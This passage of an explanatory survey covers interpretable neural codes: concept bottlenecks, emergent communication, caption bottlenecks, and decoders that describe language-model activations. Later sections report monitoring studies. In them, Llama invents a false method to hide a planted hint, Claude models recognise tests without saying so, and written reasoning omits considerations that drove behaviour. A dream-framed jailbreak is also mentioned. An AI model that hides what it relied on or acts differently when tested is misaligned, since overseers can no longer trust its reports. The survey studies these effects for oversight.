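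In the main comparison, the concept scores were right 86.6% of the time and edits succeeded 47.3% of the time, compared with 25.6% for edits in an earlier generator trained from scratch with a concept layer. Training was also faster, taking 29.5 hours on one V100 processor for a diffusion model instead of 240. But Kulkarni and colleagues also tested a version without a bottleneck, which predicts the concepts from the generator's internal values and edits an image by searching for a small change to those values that alters the prediction. This version's edits succeeded 51.1% of the time, and it produced better images and took 8.3 hours to train. Sending the image through named concepts therefore did not improve steering. Its advantage is that the scores a person reads are among the values used to produce the picture.

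*Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing* (Andersson, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to living cells. The model, scCBGM, takes the activity levels of a cell's genes and encodes them into known concepts ĉ, such as the cell's type and the drugs it has received, and unknown factors u. To predict what a particular immune cell would look like after a treatment it never had, a researcher changes the treatment in ĉ, keeps u the same and decodes the result.

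The decoder's skip connections start at the bottleneck instead of going around it, so the code stays complete. They supply ĉ again at every layer, which helps when the concept labels are noisy. Andersson and colleagues penalize the covariance between u and the concepts to keep concept information out of u. This removes linear relationships but can miss others. For example, suppose an unknown factor is always 1 in untreated cells and equally often 0 or 2 in treated ones. Its average is 1 in both groups, so its covariance with treatment is zero, yet its value shows exactly which cells received the drug.

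Nobody can measure the same cell both with and without a treatment, so Andersson and colleagues tested individual edits on simulated cells, for which they knew the right answer. These edits were accurate. On three real datasets, they could compare only whole populations of cells, and they describe the results as competitive to strong.

### Thirty-three thousand concepts

Bird models can use a list of 112 attributes, but a language model needs concepts for nearly any subject. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) used software to extract hundreds of millions of short tags from millions of documents and merge them into over 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator to label more than a trillion tokens of text, and used the labels to train Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters that writes by filling in masked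 words. Its concept layer is just before the output.

The model scores each candidate word by adding up contributions, so a person can calculate exactly how much a concept raised or lowered that score. A list of concepts can't cover everything in a text, so designs of this kind add an unnamed channel, trained to hold different information from the named concepts. Steerling-8B also has a residual, which carries what the concepts miss. Madsen and colleagues report that in larger models, more of the prediction came through the concepts and less through the residual. Although the sum is exact, it explains a prediction only to the extent that the important contributions are named correctly.

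On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average score of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing for training. That gap reflects both the concept layer and the smaller amount of training. In a fairer test, the developers trained models with and without the layer over a thousandfold range of computing. The models with the layer performed slightly worse, but the difference did not grow with scale. These are the developers' own results, but they are evidence against the assumption that readable concepts must reduce performance more as models grow.

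Such a layer may not still be a bottleneck. Language models of this size typically pass about 4,000 values per token from layer to layer, so a layer with 33,000 concepts is wider than the layers before it. Adding unnamed concepts could take the total past 100,000, about 25 times the width of those earlier layers.

A concept layer with enough values need not restrict anything. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that even random weights can preserve accuracy in such a layer, because a linear classifier can undo the scrambling they cause. A designer could name the scrambled values "beak", "wing" and "tail" without affecting the accuracy.

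Whether a concept layer is a bottleneck depends on how much information it can carry. Suppose the layer has 100,000 concepts, each either on or off, and exactly 20 are on for each token. There are about 2²⁷¹ ways to choose those 20, so the layer carries at most about 271 bits per token. By comparison, a vector of 4,096 values at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. The concept layer would therefore be a severe bottleneck despite its width, and a person would have to read only 20 names per token. It would not be a bottleneck if all 100,000 values could vary freely, or if a residual carried the information the concepts left out. Sparse autoencoders are easier to read than dense codes because they also limit the number of active values.

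### Choosing where a concept sits

Labeling every concept in every example is expensive, and some methods need much less labeling. The designer chooses in advance which part of the code will represent a concept, and training determines what the rest of the code represents.

Cloud and colleagues did this in *Gradient Routing* (2024) with an autoencoder for handwritten digits. They wanted one half of the code to hold the digits 0 to 4 and the other half to hold 5 to 9. Every image passes through the whole code as usual, but the training signal returns to the encoder through only one half. If z is the code and m is a list with 1 for the chosen half and 0 for the other, the decoder receives

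m ⊙ z + (1 − m) ⊙ stop(z)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Stop(z) has the same value as z, but backpropagation treats it as a constant. An image of a 3 therefore adjusts the encoder only through the first half of the code. As a check, Cloud and colleagues trained a separate decoder on the second half alone. It could reproduce the digits 5 to 9 but not 0 to 4. The only label the method needs for each image is its group. However, it gives a meaning only to each half as a whole, so the individual values are no easier to interpret than before.

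*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) trains small autoencoders on colors and labels only a tiny share of the examples. Training pulls the codes of the labeled examples toward a direction the designer picked. Suppose every code has length 1 and the designer picks a = (1, 0, 0, 0) for red. A penalty of 1 − z · a would be 0.4 for a labeled red example with the code z = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), and zero when z reached a. Training arranges the codes of the unlabeled colors around a.

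The designer already knows which direction represents red, so nobody has to search for it after training. Setting the first coordinate to zero removes red from one output, and deleting the weights attached to that coordinate removes it permanently. Either change also affects any color whose code overlaps with the red direction, as orange's probably would. Colors and digits are much simpler than most things people want to control, and both methods require knowing beforehand which concept will matter.

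### Do concepts help people decide?

Researchers usually test corrections by copying the true values from a dataset, which doesn't show whether people notice wrong concepts or benefit from correcting them. Bogani and colleagues tested this with 705 online participants. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people sorted photographs of birds into two species of sparrow. Each person classified ten items and got no feedback.

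Some participants had no help. Others saw only the model's answer, the answer with six concepts, or the answer with six concepts that they could switch on and off to see how the answer changed. The email concepts included time pressure and a request for a reply, and the bird concepts included a striped chest and a white throat. The researchers chose the ten items so that the model was right on eight.

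| Help | Emails: people's accuracy | Sparrows: people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, and the three did not differ significantly. When the model's answer was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. For sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but neither was significantly better than the group that saw only the answer. The model alone would have scored 80% on these items, so the best groups improved on it by about 3 points.

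People were more likely to change a concept when the model had it wrong. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. The gap was smaller for emails, at 22% and 9%, perhaps because people can disagree about whether a message conveys time pressure. Sparrow classifications were right 88% of the time when the person had changed at least one concept and 79% of the time when they had changed none. For emails, changing concepts made no significant difference to accuracy.

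About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Without them, accuracy in that sparrow group rises to 86%, barely significantly better than for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). This comparison is weaker than the others because the people who used the controls may have been trying harder. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, which makes effort less likely to be the whole explanation. But this doesn't rule effort out, since trying harder may help more with unfamiliar birds than with emails.

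People who used the controls were also less inclined than those who saw only the answer to agree that the system could outperform a novice, perhaps because they had noticed its mistakes. The conditions in the sparrow study were also favorable. The researchers picked photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand, and participants chose between two species rather than the 200 in the full dataset.

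## Can people learn to read a code that a network invents?

People can learn parts of some invented codes, mostly short ones whose values correspond to things people would notice anyway. Networks seldom develop such codes unless a designer adds labels or restrictions. Most experiments on invented codes use other networks as the learners, so there is much less evidence about people.

People often compare an encoder and a decoder to two speakers of a language because each code value has meaning only by agreement between them. If the encoder outputs symbol 7 for a red square, the decoder must produce a red square from symbol 7, but any other unused symbol would work as well. With four inputs and four symbols there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 equally good codes, and with 64 of each there are about 10⁸⁹. This is the discrete counterpart of the freedom to rotate or bend a continuous code. Human words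 are arbitrary too, but each new generation has to be able to learn them, whereas ordinary training doesn't require a network's code to be one that people can learn.

### A sender and a receiver

To study how such agreements form, researchers use the signaling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, trained two networks on a simple version:

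1. The sender receives one of 1,000 items. As with words, some are much more frequent than others. The most frequent comes up 13% of the time and the least frequent a thousand times less often.
2. The sender outputs symbols from a fixed alphabet, one at a time, until it outputs a stop symbol or reaches a maximum length.
3. The receiver gets the message but not the item, and assigns a probability to each of the 1,000 items.
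4. Training lowers a loss that is smaller when the receiver gives the correct item a higher probability.

Picking a symbol is an all-or-nothing step, so ordinary backpropagation can't carry the error signal through it to the sender. The training method instead samples messages and makes the ones that led to a low loss more probable. Chaabouni and colleagues point out that the two networks together can be seen as a discrete autoencoder, with the message as its code. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) describes other versions in which the receiver must reproduce only part of the input, or a transformed version of it.

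In human languages, frequent words tend to be short. The networks instead gave the most frequent items the longest messages. With an alphabet of 40 symbols and a maximum length of 30, the average message, weighted by frequency, had 29.4 symbols, compared with 3.7 for English words and 2.3 for the shortest possible code. Many messages repeated one symbol over and over.

Untrained senders showed no bias toward long messages, so Chaabouni and colleagues looked at untrained receivers. The long messages put the receivers' internal values further apart than other codes did, which makes the items easier to tell apart, and the loss did not penalize length. When the researchers added a penalty of 0.5 per symbol, the average message length fell to 7.2 and frequent items got shorter messages, although fewer training runs succeeded. A common explanation for short everyday words is that speaking takes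 effort, and the sender had no similar pressure before the researchers added the penalty.

The message was also a very loose bottleneck. Messages of up to 30 symbols can carry about 153 bits, while telling 1,000 items apart takes only about 10 bits. A tighter limit might seem enough to produce a code more like language.

### Sixty-four objects, twelve meanings

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tightened the limit in stages. Their game has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colors, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or filled. One network, the answerer, receives an object, and another, the questioner, receives a task such as "color and shape". The questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. After a second such exchange, the questioner outputs the two attributes. Kottur and colleagues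 trained the networks on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer keeps a memory of round one | Both attributes right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

All three versions were perfect on the training objects, and random guessing would get both attributes right 6% of the time.

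When the questioner and the answerer had 64 symbols each, the answerer's two replies mostly didn't depend on the questions and together served as a label for the whole object. A filled red triangle could be 14 followed by 31, or 40 followed by 1. A person would have to memorize a list of these labels to read the code, and the list wouldn't help with an object that wasn't on it.

The second version has one question symbol for each attribute and one answer symbol for each of the 12 attribute values, so each symbol could have stood for a single attribute or value. Instead, the questioner encoded the whole task in its first symbol. The meaning of the answerer's symbols depended on the task and the round, so a reply in round two could not be understood without the reply in round one.

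In the third version, each symbol came to have a stable use. The questioner's Y stood for shape, X for color and Z for style. After Y, the reply 2 meant square, and after X, the reply 4 meant red. A person who learned the three question symbols and the 12 meanings of the replies could follow the exchange for every object and every task, except when the answerer made a mistake on a new object.

Kottur and colleagues reduced the answerer's alphabet and removed its memory together, so their results don't separate the two effects. The small alphabet alone probably wouldn't have made the code easy to learn. For a given task, two replies from an alphabet of four make 16 pairs, exactly enough for the 16 combinations of values. There are about 21 trillion ways to match the pairs to the combinations, and only 1,152 of them use one reply for each attribute. An answerer without memory has no record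 of which round it is in, so it has to treat a question the same way in every round. Removing the memory made the code easier for people to learn without changing the number of bits.

### Measuring order in a code

A code like the third one is compositional, which means that the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts. Keresztury and Bruni (2020), in *Compositional properties of emergent languages in deep learning*, complain that researchers often call a code compositional after only looking at the messages or labeling the symbols by hand. A common numerical measure is topographic similarity, which is the correlation, across all pairs of inputs, between how different the two inputs are and how different their messages are.

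Here are two codes for four objects:

| Object | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 11 | 11 |
| Blue circle | 12 | 12 |
| Red square | 21 | 22 |
| Red circle | 22 | 21 |

The distance between two objects is the number of attributes that differ, and between two messages it is the number of positions that differ. The object distances for the six pairs, in order from blue square and blue circle to red square and red circle, are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1. Code A's message distances are the same, so its topographic similarity, the correlation between the two lists, is 1. Code B's message distances are 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, so its similarity is −0.5. Of the 24 ways to assign these messages to the objects, eight give a similarity of 1 and the other 16 give −0.5.

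In code B, the first symbol still gives the color, but a second symbol of 1 means "square" on a blue object and "circle" on a red one, so a reader has to know the color to work out the shape. This difficulty grows with the number of attributes. For the 64 objects that Kottur and colleagues used, a reader would have to learn 12 meanings in a fully compositional code and 64 in an arbitrary one.

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes a simpler test of whether networks can communicate about a blue square after training only on other blue things and other squares. Many researchers had assumed that only a compositional code could pass. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020), Chaabouni and colleagues found no correlation between how compositional a code was and how well it handled new combinations. With a large enough set of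 inputs, the networks learned to handle them whether or not their codes were compositional. New receivers did learn more compositional codes more easily, even when their architecture differed from the original networks', which bears on whether people could learn such codes.

That advantage may not be general. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (Kharitonov, 2020) showed that non-compositional codes can be as quick to learn as compositional ones, or quicker, depending on the task. For example, suppose the receiver only has to separate blue squares and red circles from the other two objects. It needs only the second symbol in code B, but both symbols in code A. Training on this task would therefore not favor code A, even though a person would find it tidier.

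### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested codes on people. Each participant saw two pictures decoded from different codes, and moved sliders for the first code until its picture matched the second by at least 90%. After trying for 30 seconds, participants could skip to the next pair.

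The pictures in one dataset were the small shapes of dSprites, and those in the other were curves made by adding a wave to a sloping line. Every code had five values. For each dataset, fifteen people recruited online tried three models: an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder, and a decoder whose five inputs were the true factors, such as size and position.

| Model | Shapes matched | Curves matched |
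|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 15% | 34% |
| Variational autoencoder | 51% | 63% |
| True factors | 75% | 83% |

All three codes for the shapes had the same small number of values, yet people succeeded five times as often with the disentangled code as with the ordinary autoencoder's. This is good evidence that having few values isn't enough to make a code usable by people.

Ross and colleagues also asked a few students to think aloud as they worked. One identified all five true factors of the shapes almost immediately. With the variational autoencoder, the same student found two sliders that each moved the shape diagonally, as they would if the model had rotated the horizontal and vertical axes. The student could make no sense of the ordinary autoencoder's sliders.

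Matching a target is a better test of steering than of reading, because the screen showed the match as a percentage, and a person could nudge each slider in turn and keep any change that raised it. Students did this with codes they didn't understand, and one said it took so little thought that you could hold a conversation at the same time. When they understood the sliders, they could often set them all in one pass, knowing beforehand which way to move each one.

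The names people give to sliders are more direct evidence of whether they can read a code. For pictures of handwritten digits, the most successful model had five sliders and a separate selector for the digit, which Ross and colleagues trained using digit labels. People matched 73% of targets with this model, compared with 38% for the ordinary autoencoder. Five students named its sliders independently, and no one claimed to understand the whole code. Their names for one slider roughly agreed, including "Rotation", "LR Skew" and "ccw" (counterclockwise), but they did not agree on another, which they gave names such as "up", "Widthish" and "paint white".

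Doubling the number of sliders to ten lowered the figures only slightly, to 71% for the model with the digit selector and 35% for the autoencoder, but these averages exclude everyone who failed to match any of the seven targets. Ross and colleagues kept 88% of the people who used the ten-slider model with the digit selector and only 42% of those who used the ten-slider autoencoder. If everyone they excluded had matched nothing, the true rates would be about 62% and 15%. Because human working memory is limited, they suspect that a code of 100 values may be unreadable in principle unless only a few of the values matter at a time.

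A different test gave misleading results. People looked at example pictures and guessed whether one hidden value was low, medium or high. For the curves, they were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. They were matching pictures by eye, and some true factors look the same at both ends of their range. For example, a rotation of nearly 360 degrees looks like no rotation. So a high score on this kind of test doesn't necessarily mean that people understand the code.

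### What four grandmasters learned

Experts have also learned from a network's internal values when nobody could name what those values represented. AlphaZero is a chess system that learned by playing against itself and plays better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched its network for concepts that people don't have.

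They defined a concept as a direction v in one layer. AlphaZero compares possible continuations of a game before it moves, so the researchers could record the activations z⁺ along the line it chose and z⁻ along a line it rejected. They looked for a direction with

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, and chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values so that it would involve few units. In some cases the chosen line avoided something, and they reversed the inequality.

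They then discarded most of the directions, keeping only those that met two conditions. Training an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that fit the direction had to help it choose better moves in other positions of the same kind. Activations from AlphaZero's games also had to describe the direction better than activations from human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried a set of puzzles built from these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

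This is encouraging, but the study is small and has no control group. Grandmasters who had studied unrelated AlphaZero games might also have improved, because they would have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think such priming affects players at this level less. They also report a standard error of 0.12 for the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, which seems too small. If each concept counts as one observation, there were eight rises, three ties and two falls, with a net gain of 11 puzzles. Since each change is a whole number of puzzles, the standard error can't be below about 0.32. The gain might still be statistically significant, but by a smaller margin.

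The grandmasters didn't learn to read the network's code, because they saw only positions and moves, never activations or names for concepts. Someone can learn to play AlphaZero's move this way without knowing what the values in the layer stand for. Even the researchers could describe the concepts only loosely, and they warned that their explanations might miss part of the meaning.

The concepts came from wide layers rather than a narrow one. Schut and colleagues searched two layers, each with 16,384 values, more than twice as many as the 7,616 in the network's input, though they describe one of them as the last in the "main bottleneck". The network also has a layer of 64 values, but human and AlphaZero games both used all 64 of its dimensions, so there was no sign of new concepts there. The people who prepared the lessons made the material learnable by choosing directions and finding good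 examples.

People already know some of the concepts that chess networks represent. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from AlphaZero's activations, although it trained without human games. In some networks, later layers may match human concepts less well. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65%. Someone who relies on familiar concepts to interpret such a network could therefore understand its early steps but not the later ones that make it strong.

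### Designing a code for its readers

Instead of hoping for a readable code, designers could train for one. One proposal from AI safety research starts from a network with a true bottleneck, through which all the information has to pass, and adds two translators. The first turns the code h into a form that people use, such as written text, and the second turns the text back into a code. (The proposal also considers patterns of brain activity instead of text, but people can't read those either.)

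Two measures, borrowed from machine translation, would guide the training. Adequacy is how well the second translator can recover the original code. Fluency is how natural the translation is, judged by how likely it would be among things that people really write. If A is the first translator, B the second and p the probability that a model of ordinary text assigns, one way to write the combined loss is

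task loss + α‖h − B(A(h))‖² − β log p(A(h))

The second term rewards adequacy and the third rewards fluency, with weights α and β. The network and the translators would learn together, which would push the network toward codes that translate well.

The two measures conflict. A translator could write the 1,024 bits of Ting's galaxy code as 1,024 words, each "yes" or "no", which would be perfectly adequate but very unnatural. "A bright galaxy, tilted to the left" is natural but fits thousands of galaxies. If English carries roughly one bit per letter, a natural description that preserved every bit would need about 1,000 letters, or 200 words, for each small picture. Much of that precision is probably unnecessary, but a large network could still produce text much faster than anyone could read it.

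Good scores on both measures wouldn't guarantee an accurate translation. The translators might, for example, swap the meanings of ordinary words. Machine translation systems avoid this by learning from some sentences people have already translated, but a network's code has no such examples unless someone makes them.

The second half of the proposal is to redesign the code to resemble a language and have people learn it. The code would be sparse, with few values active at once; discrete, so that the same symbols recur; and local, so that later layers mostly combine neighboring symbols, much as readers group nearby words. Each symbol would have its own color or orientation on the screen, and people would learn by seeing codes next to their inputs and outputs. Eric Drexler has made a related proposal for more language-like internal representations, which people could interpret and manipulate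 more easily.

The usual way to make a code discrete is vector quantization, the rounding to a fixed list that Rombach and colleagues used in their image generator. If the list, called a codebook, contains the vectors e₁, e₂ and so on, the encoder's output z becomes the symbol

k = argminⱼ ‖z − eⱼ‖²

Suppose the codebook holds (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the encoder outputs (0.8, 0.3). The squared distances are 0.73, 0.13 and 1.13, so the code is symbol 2 and the decoder receives (1, 0).

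Researchers have tested parts of this design separately. Vector quantization works well for compression, but in the image code with a 32 by 32 grid, a person would have to read 1,024 symbols per image, each drawn from a codebook of 16,384. The game with 64 objects shows that symbols can be discrete and still have no stable meaning. Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record, so they only partly support the case for sparsity. None of the experiments described here tests locality, and none has people practice reading a sparse, discrete code until they become fluent or give up.

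A simple first trial could use the codes from the game with 64 objects. Researchers could teach one group the first code's messages for 80% of the objects and another group the third code's, then ask both groups to read the messages for the remaining objects. If people could read new messages only in the third code, that would show that they benefit from the same kind of order that helped new networks learn. But 12 meanings are a very small vocabulary, so success would be only weak evidence that people could learn a codebook of 16,384 entries.

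## Can a bottleneck be made of ordinary words?

A network can pass everything through ordinary text and still work well. A person can read such a bottleneck without learning a new code. But training a system to classify or reconstruct things accurately doesn't ensure that its words are true, or that the network uses them with their ordinary meanings.

### Recognizing birds from captions

In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) classify images using a classifier whose only input is text. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, writes several captions for each image, usually five. Its prompt directs it to describe details such as color, shape and texture, and discourages naming the object. A filter then replaces any class name that still appears, so "a cardinal on a branch" would become "the object on a branch". A separate language model, RoBERTa, scores every class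 from each caption, and the system averages these scores.

Cagliyan and colleagues train the two stages separately to prevent leakage, a problem in models with named concepts. The captioning model stays fixed while the classifier trains, so the classifier's errors can't change the captions, and words can't take on meanings private to the two models.

The table compares the accuracy of this system with that of HybridCBM, a concept bottleneck model that works from image features.

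| Dataset | Captions only | HybridCBM |
|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 96.4% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 81.1% | 86.2% |
| CUB (birds) | 76.9% | 84.3% |
| ImageNet | 73.9% | 83.7% |
| Flowers-102 | 84.2% | 99.2% |

The systems use different pretrained models, so the gaps don't measure how much performance is lost by using text alone. Still, captions did well on dishes and badly on flowers, perhaps because flower species differ in ways that are hard to put into words.

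Cagliyan and colleagues' design, which they call leakage-free by construction, prevents only the leaks that training would create. A captioning model that recognizes a cardinal could describe a typical cardinal, including a tail hidden behind a leaf, and the filter would remove only the name. Models with named concepts did something similar on the same bird photographs.

The team also tested whether changing the text changes the classifier's answer. They took images from the 20 classes that the system most often got wrong and added to each caption a phrase that favored the correct class. Accuracy on birds rose from 41.7% to 55.5%, with similar gains on two other datasets. But they chose the phrases for their effect on the classifier and added them whether or not the picture showed the feature. The test shows that the classifier responds to the words, but not how much accuracy would improve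 if people corrected mistaken captions.

### Sixteen concepts per token

A description of a language model's activations is much harder to check than a picture's caption. Anyone can compare the caption with the picture, but nobody can look at the activations and see what they mean.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained a system to answer questions about Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model with about 8 billion parameters. For each token, an encoder takes the 4,096 activations of a middle layer, scores them against 32,768 learned directions called concepts, and keeps the 16 highest-scoring concepts. The decoder, a lightly fine-tuned copy of Llama, receives these concepts and a question in English, such as whether the assistant is assuming that the user is a woman. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to pass on information useful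 for many questions.

Choosing 16 concepts out of 32,768 takes about 196 bits, and storing their strengths at 16 bits each takes another 256. The bottleneck therefore carries at most about 450 bits per token, while the original activations take up 65,536.

Training on web text requires no labels. Llama reads 32 tokens of a passage, and the decoder has to predict the next 16 from the concepts active in the second half of those 32. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about its users. They also used software to describe each concept based on the passages where it was most active.

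To measure whether the answers were faithful, the researchers created situations in which they knew what the answer should be. In one, they asked Llama for a large prime number that it couldn't produce unaided, and included the number in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever method. The decoder revealed the hint more often than Llama did, and most often when the researchers removed the bottleneck and gave it all the activations.

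The bottleneck had mixed effects on detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful information. When the prompt presented the request as part of a dream, the decoder recognized the harmful content 50% of the time, while every other method did so less than 30% of the time. On another kind of jailbreak, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

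A person can check the decoder's answers against the 16 concepts, because the decoder has no other information about the activations. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts. Huang and colleagues treat this agreement as independent evidence. But the same description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept could be active for other reasons.

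The evidence about arithmetic mistakes is better. Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and about 30% of the time the decoder's output described Llama as considering times and dates. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected this error, which confirms that dates affect the answer.

The concepts' descriptions can mislead a reader. When a prompt implied that the user was male, two of the relevant concepts had descriptions that mentioned "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder could use these concepts as evidence of gender, but a person who took the descriptions literally would expect those names to appear in the conversation.

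### Describing activations in sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the list of concepts with free text. One copy of a language model receives an activation vector h and writes a description z of under 500 tokens. Another copy reads z and produces a vector ĥ, and training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². This is close to the proposal for two translators, one that turns a code into text and one that turns the text back into a code.

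They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation vector. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The systems for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstruction loss doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled even as the score improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. This alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then trained for reconstruction, with an added penalty that helps keep the text readable.

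The descriptions have already helped researchers find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. That language appeared in the descriptions well before the answer began, which led the researchers to training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not.

The descriptions also suggested when a model recognized a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any token's description mentioned being tested. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model itself never mentioned a test. They flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. These results suggest that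 the descriptions track something real, although the rate doesn't measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

Many individual claims are false, however. In the Opus 4.6 descriptions, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about details. Claims that recur across neighboring tokens are more reliable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for repeated themes in the descriptions and confirm them by other methods.

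A reconstruction score can be high despite so many errors because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, it compares vectors, not claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar point using a related system by Chalnev, whose descriptions could identify an activation without fully describing it. The descriptions were enough to pick the right activation vector out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers did better at classifying the same activations.

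### Seventeen bits per token

A language model also has a bottleneck of words without any added system, because it writes one token at a time and then reads what it wrote. The layers themselves don't narrow. In Llama-3.1-8B, every layer passes on 4,096 values of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, per token. The model then picks one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, which carries at most

log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits

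The ratio is almost 3,900 to 1, but it compares two upper limits. A vector holds much less usable information than its raw size suggests, and a predictable word carries far fewer than 17 bits.

The model can partly bypass the written token, because attention lets it use values that its layers computed for earlier tokens. But this information moves only toward later layers, so layer 20 can use what layer 19 computed for an earlier token, but not what layer 30 computed. A late layer's result can reach the early layers only through the written token, so any reasoning that takes more consecutive steps than the model has layers must pass through text.

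The text is complete in the sense that someone with the model's weights could recompute every internal value from the text so far, including the prompt, and continue from there. But the model may infer something from the prompt at every step without writing it down. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, along with other Anthropic researchers, reported that their models' written reasoning sometimes left out considerations that affected what the models did.

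A model can also reason in vectors instead of tokens. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) fed the last layer's vector back in as the next input, without choosing a token. If a model assigns 60% probability to one next step and 40% to another, it has to pick one to write a token, but a vector can carry both. With GPT-2, a small older model, this method did better than written reasoning on a logic task that required searching through alternatives, but worse on school mathematics.

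Reasoning in vectors is also harder to train. When the text is known in advance, a model can learn from all its tokens at once, whereas each vector has to be computed before the next step can begin. The larger drawback for people is that thousands of numbers per step replace the written record, and there is no guarantee that any single number has a meaning. Someone could train a second model to describe the numbers, but its descriptions might contain the same kinds of errors as those of Opus 4.6.

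### Twenty-five words at a time

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something like a shared channel of words inside Claude models. They calculated how a small change to a layer's activations at one token t would change the final layer at that token and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, for t′ ≥ t

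Combining J with the matrix that converts the final layer into word scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to a single prompt.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the layer has dimensions, so these directions can span the whole layer. But only about 25 are clearly active at a typical position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, specifying which 25 would take about 330 bits. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the activations that a small number of these directions can make up. The J-space part of an activation vector never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. The J-space had meaningful content only in layers about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

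To test whether the model uses this content, they exchanged one concept for another. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor the answer, but its direction is active in the middle layers. Suppose the activations have a value of 3 along "spider" and 0 along "ant". The edit changes these to 0 and 3 and leaves everything else alone. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in this way changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

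On 50 similar questions, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A single swap, replacing "France" with "China", also changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 such question types, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when applied at double strength. Numbers were especially hard to swap.

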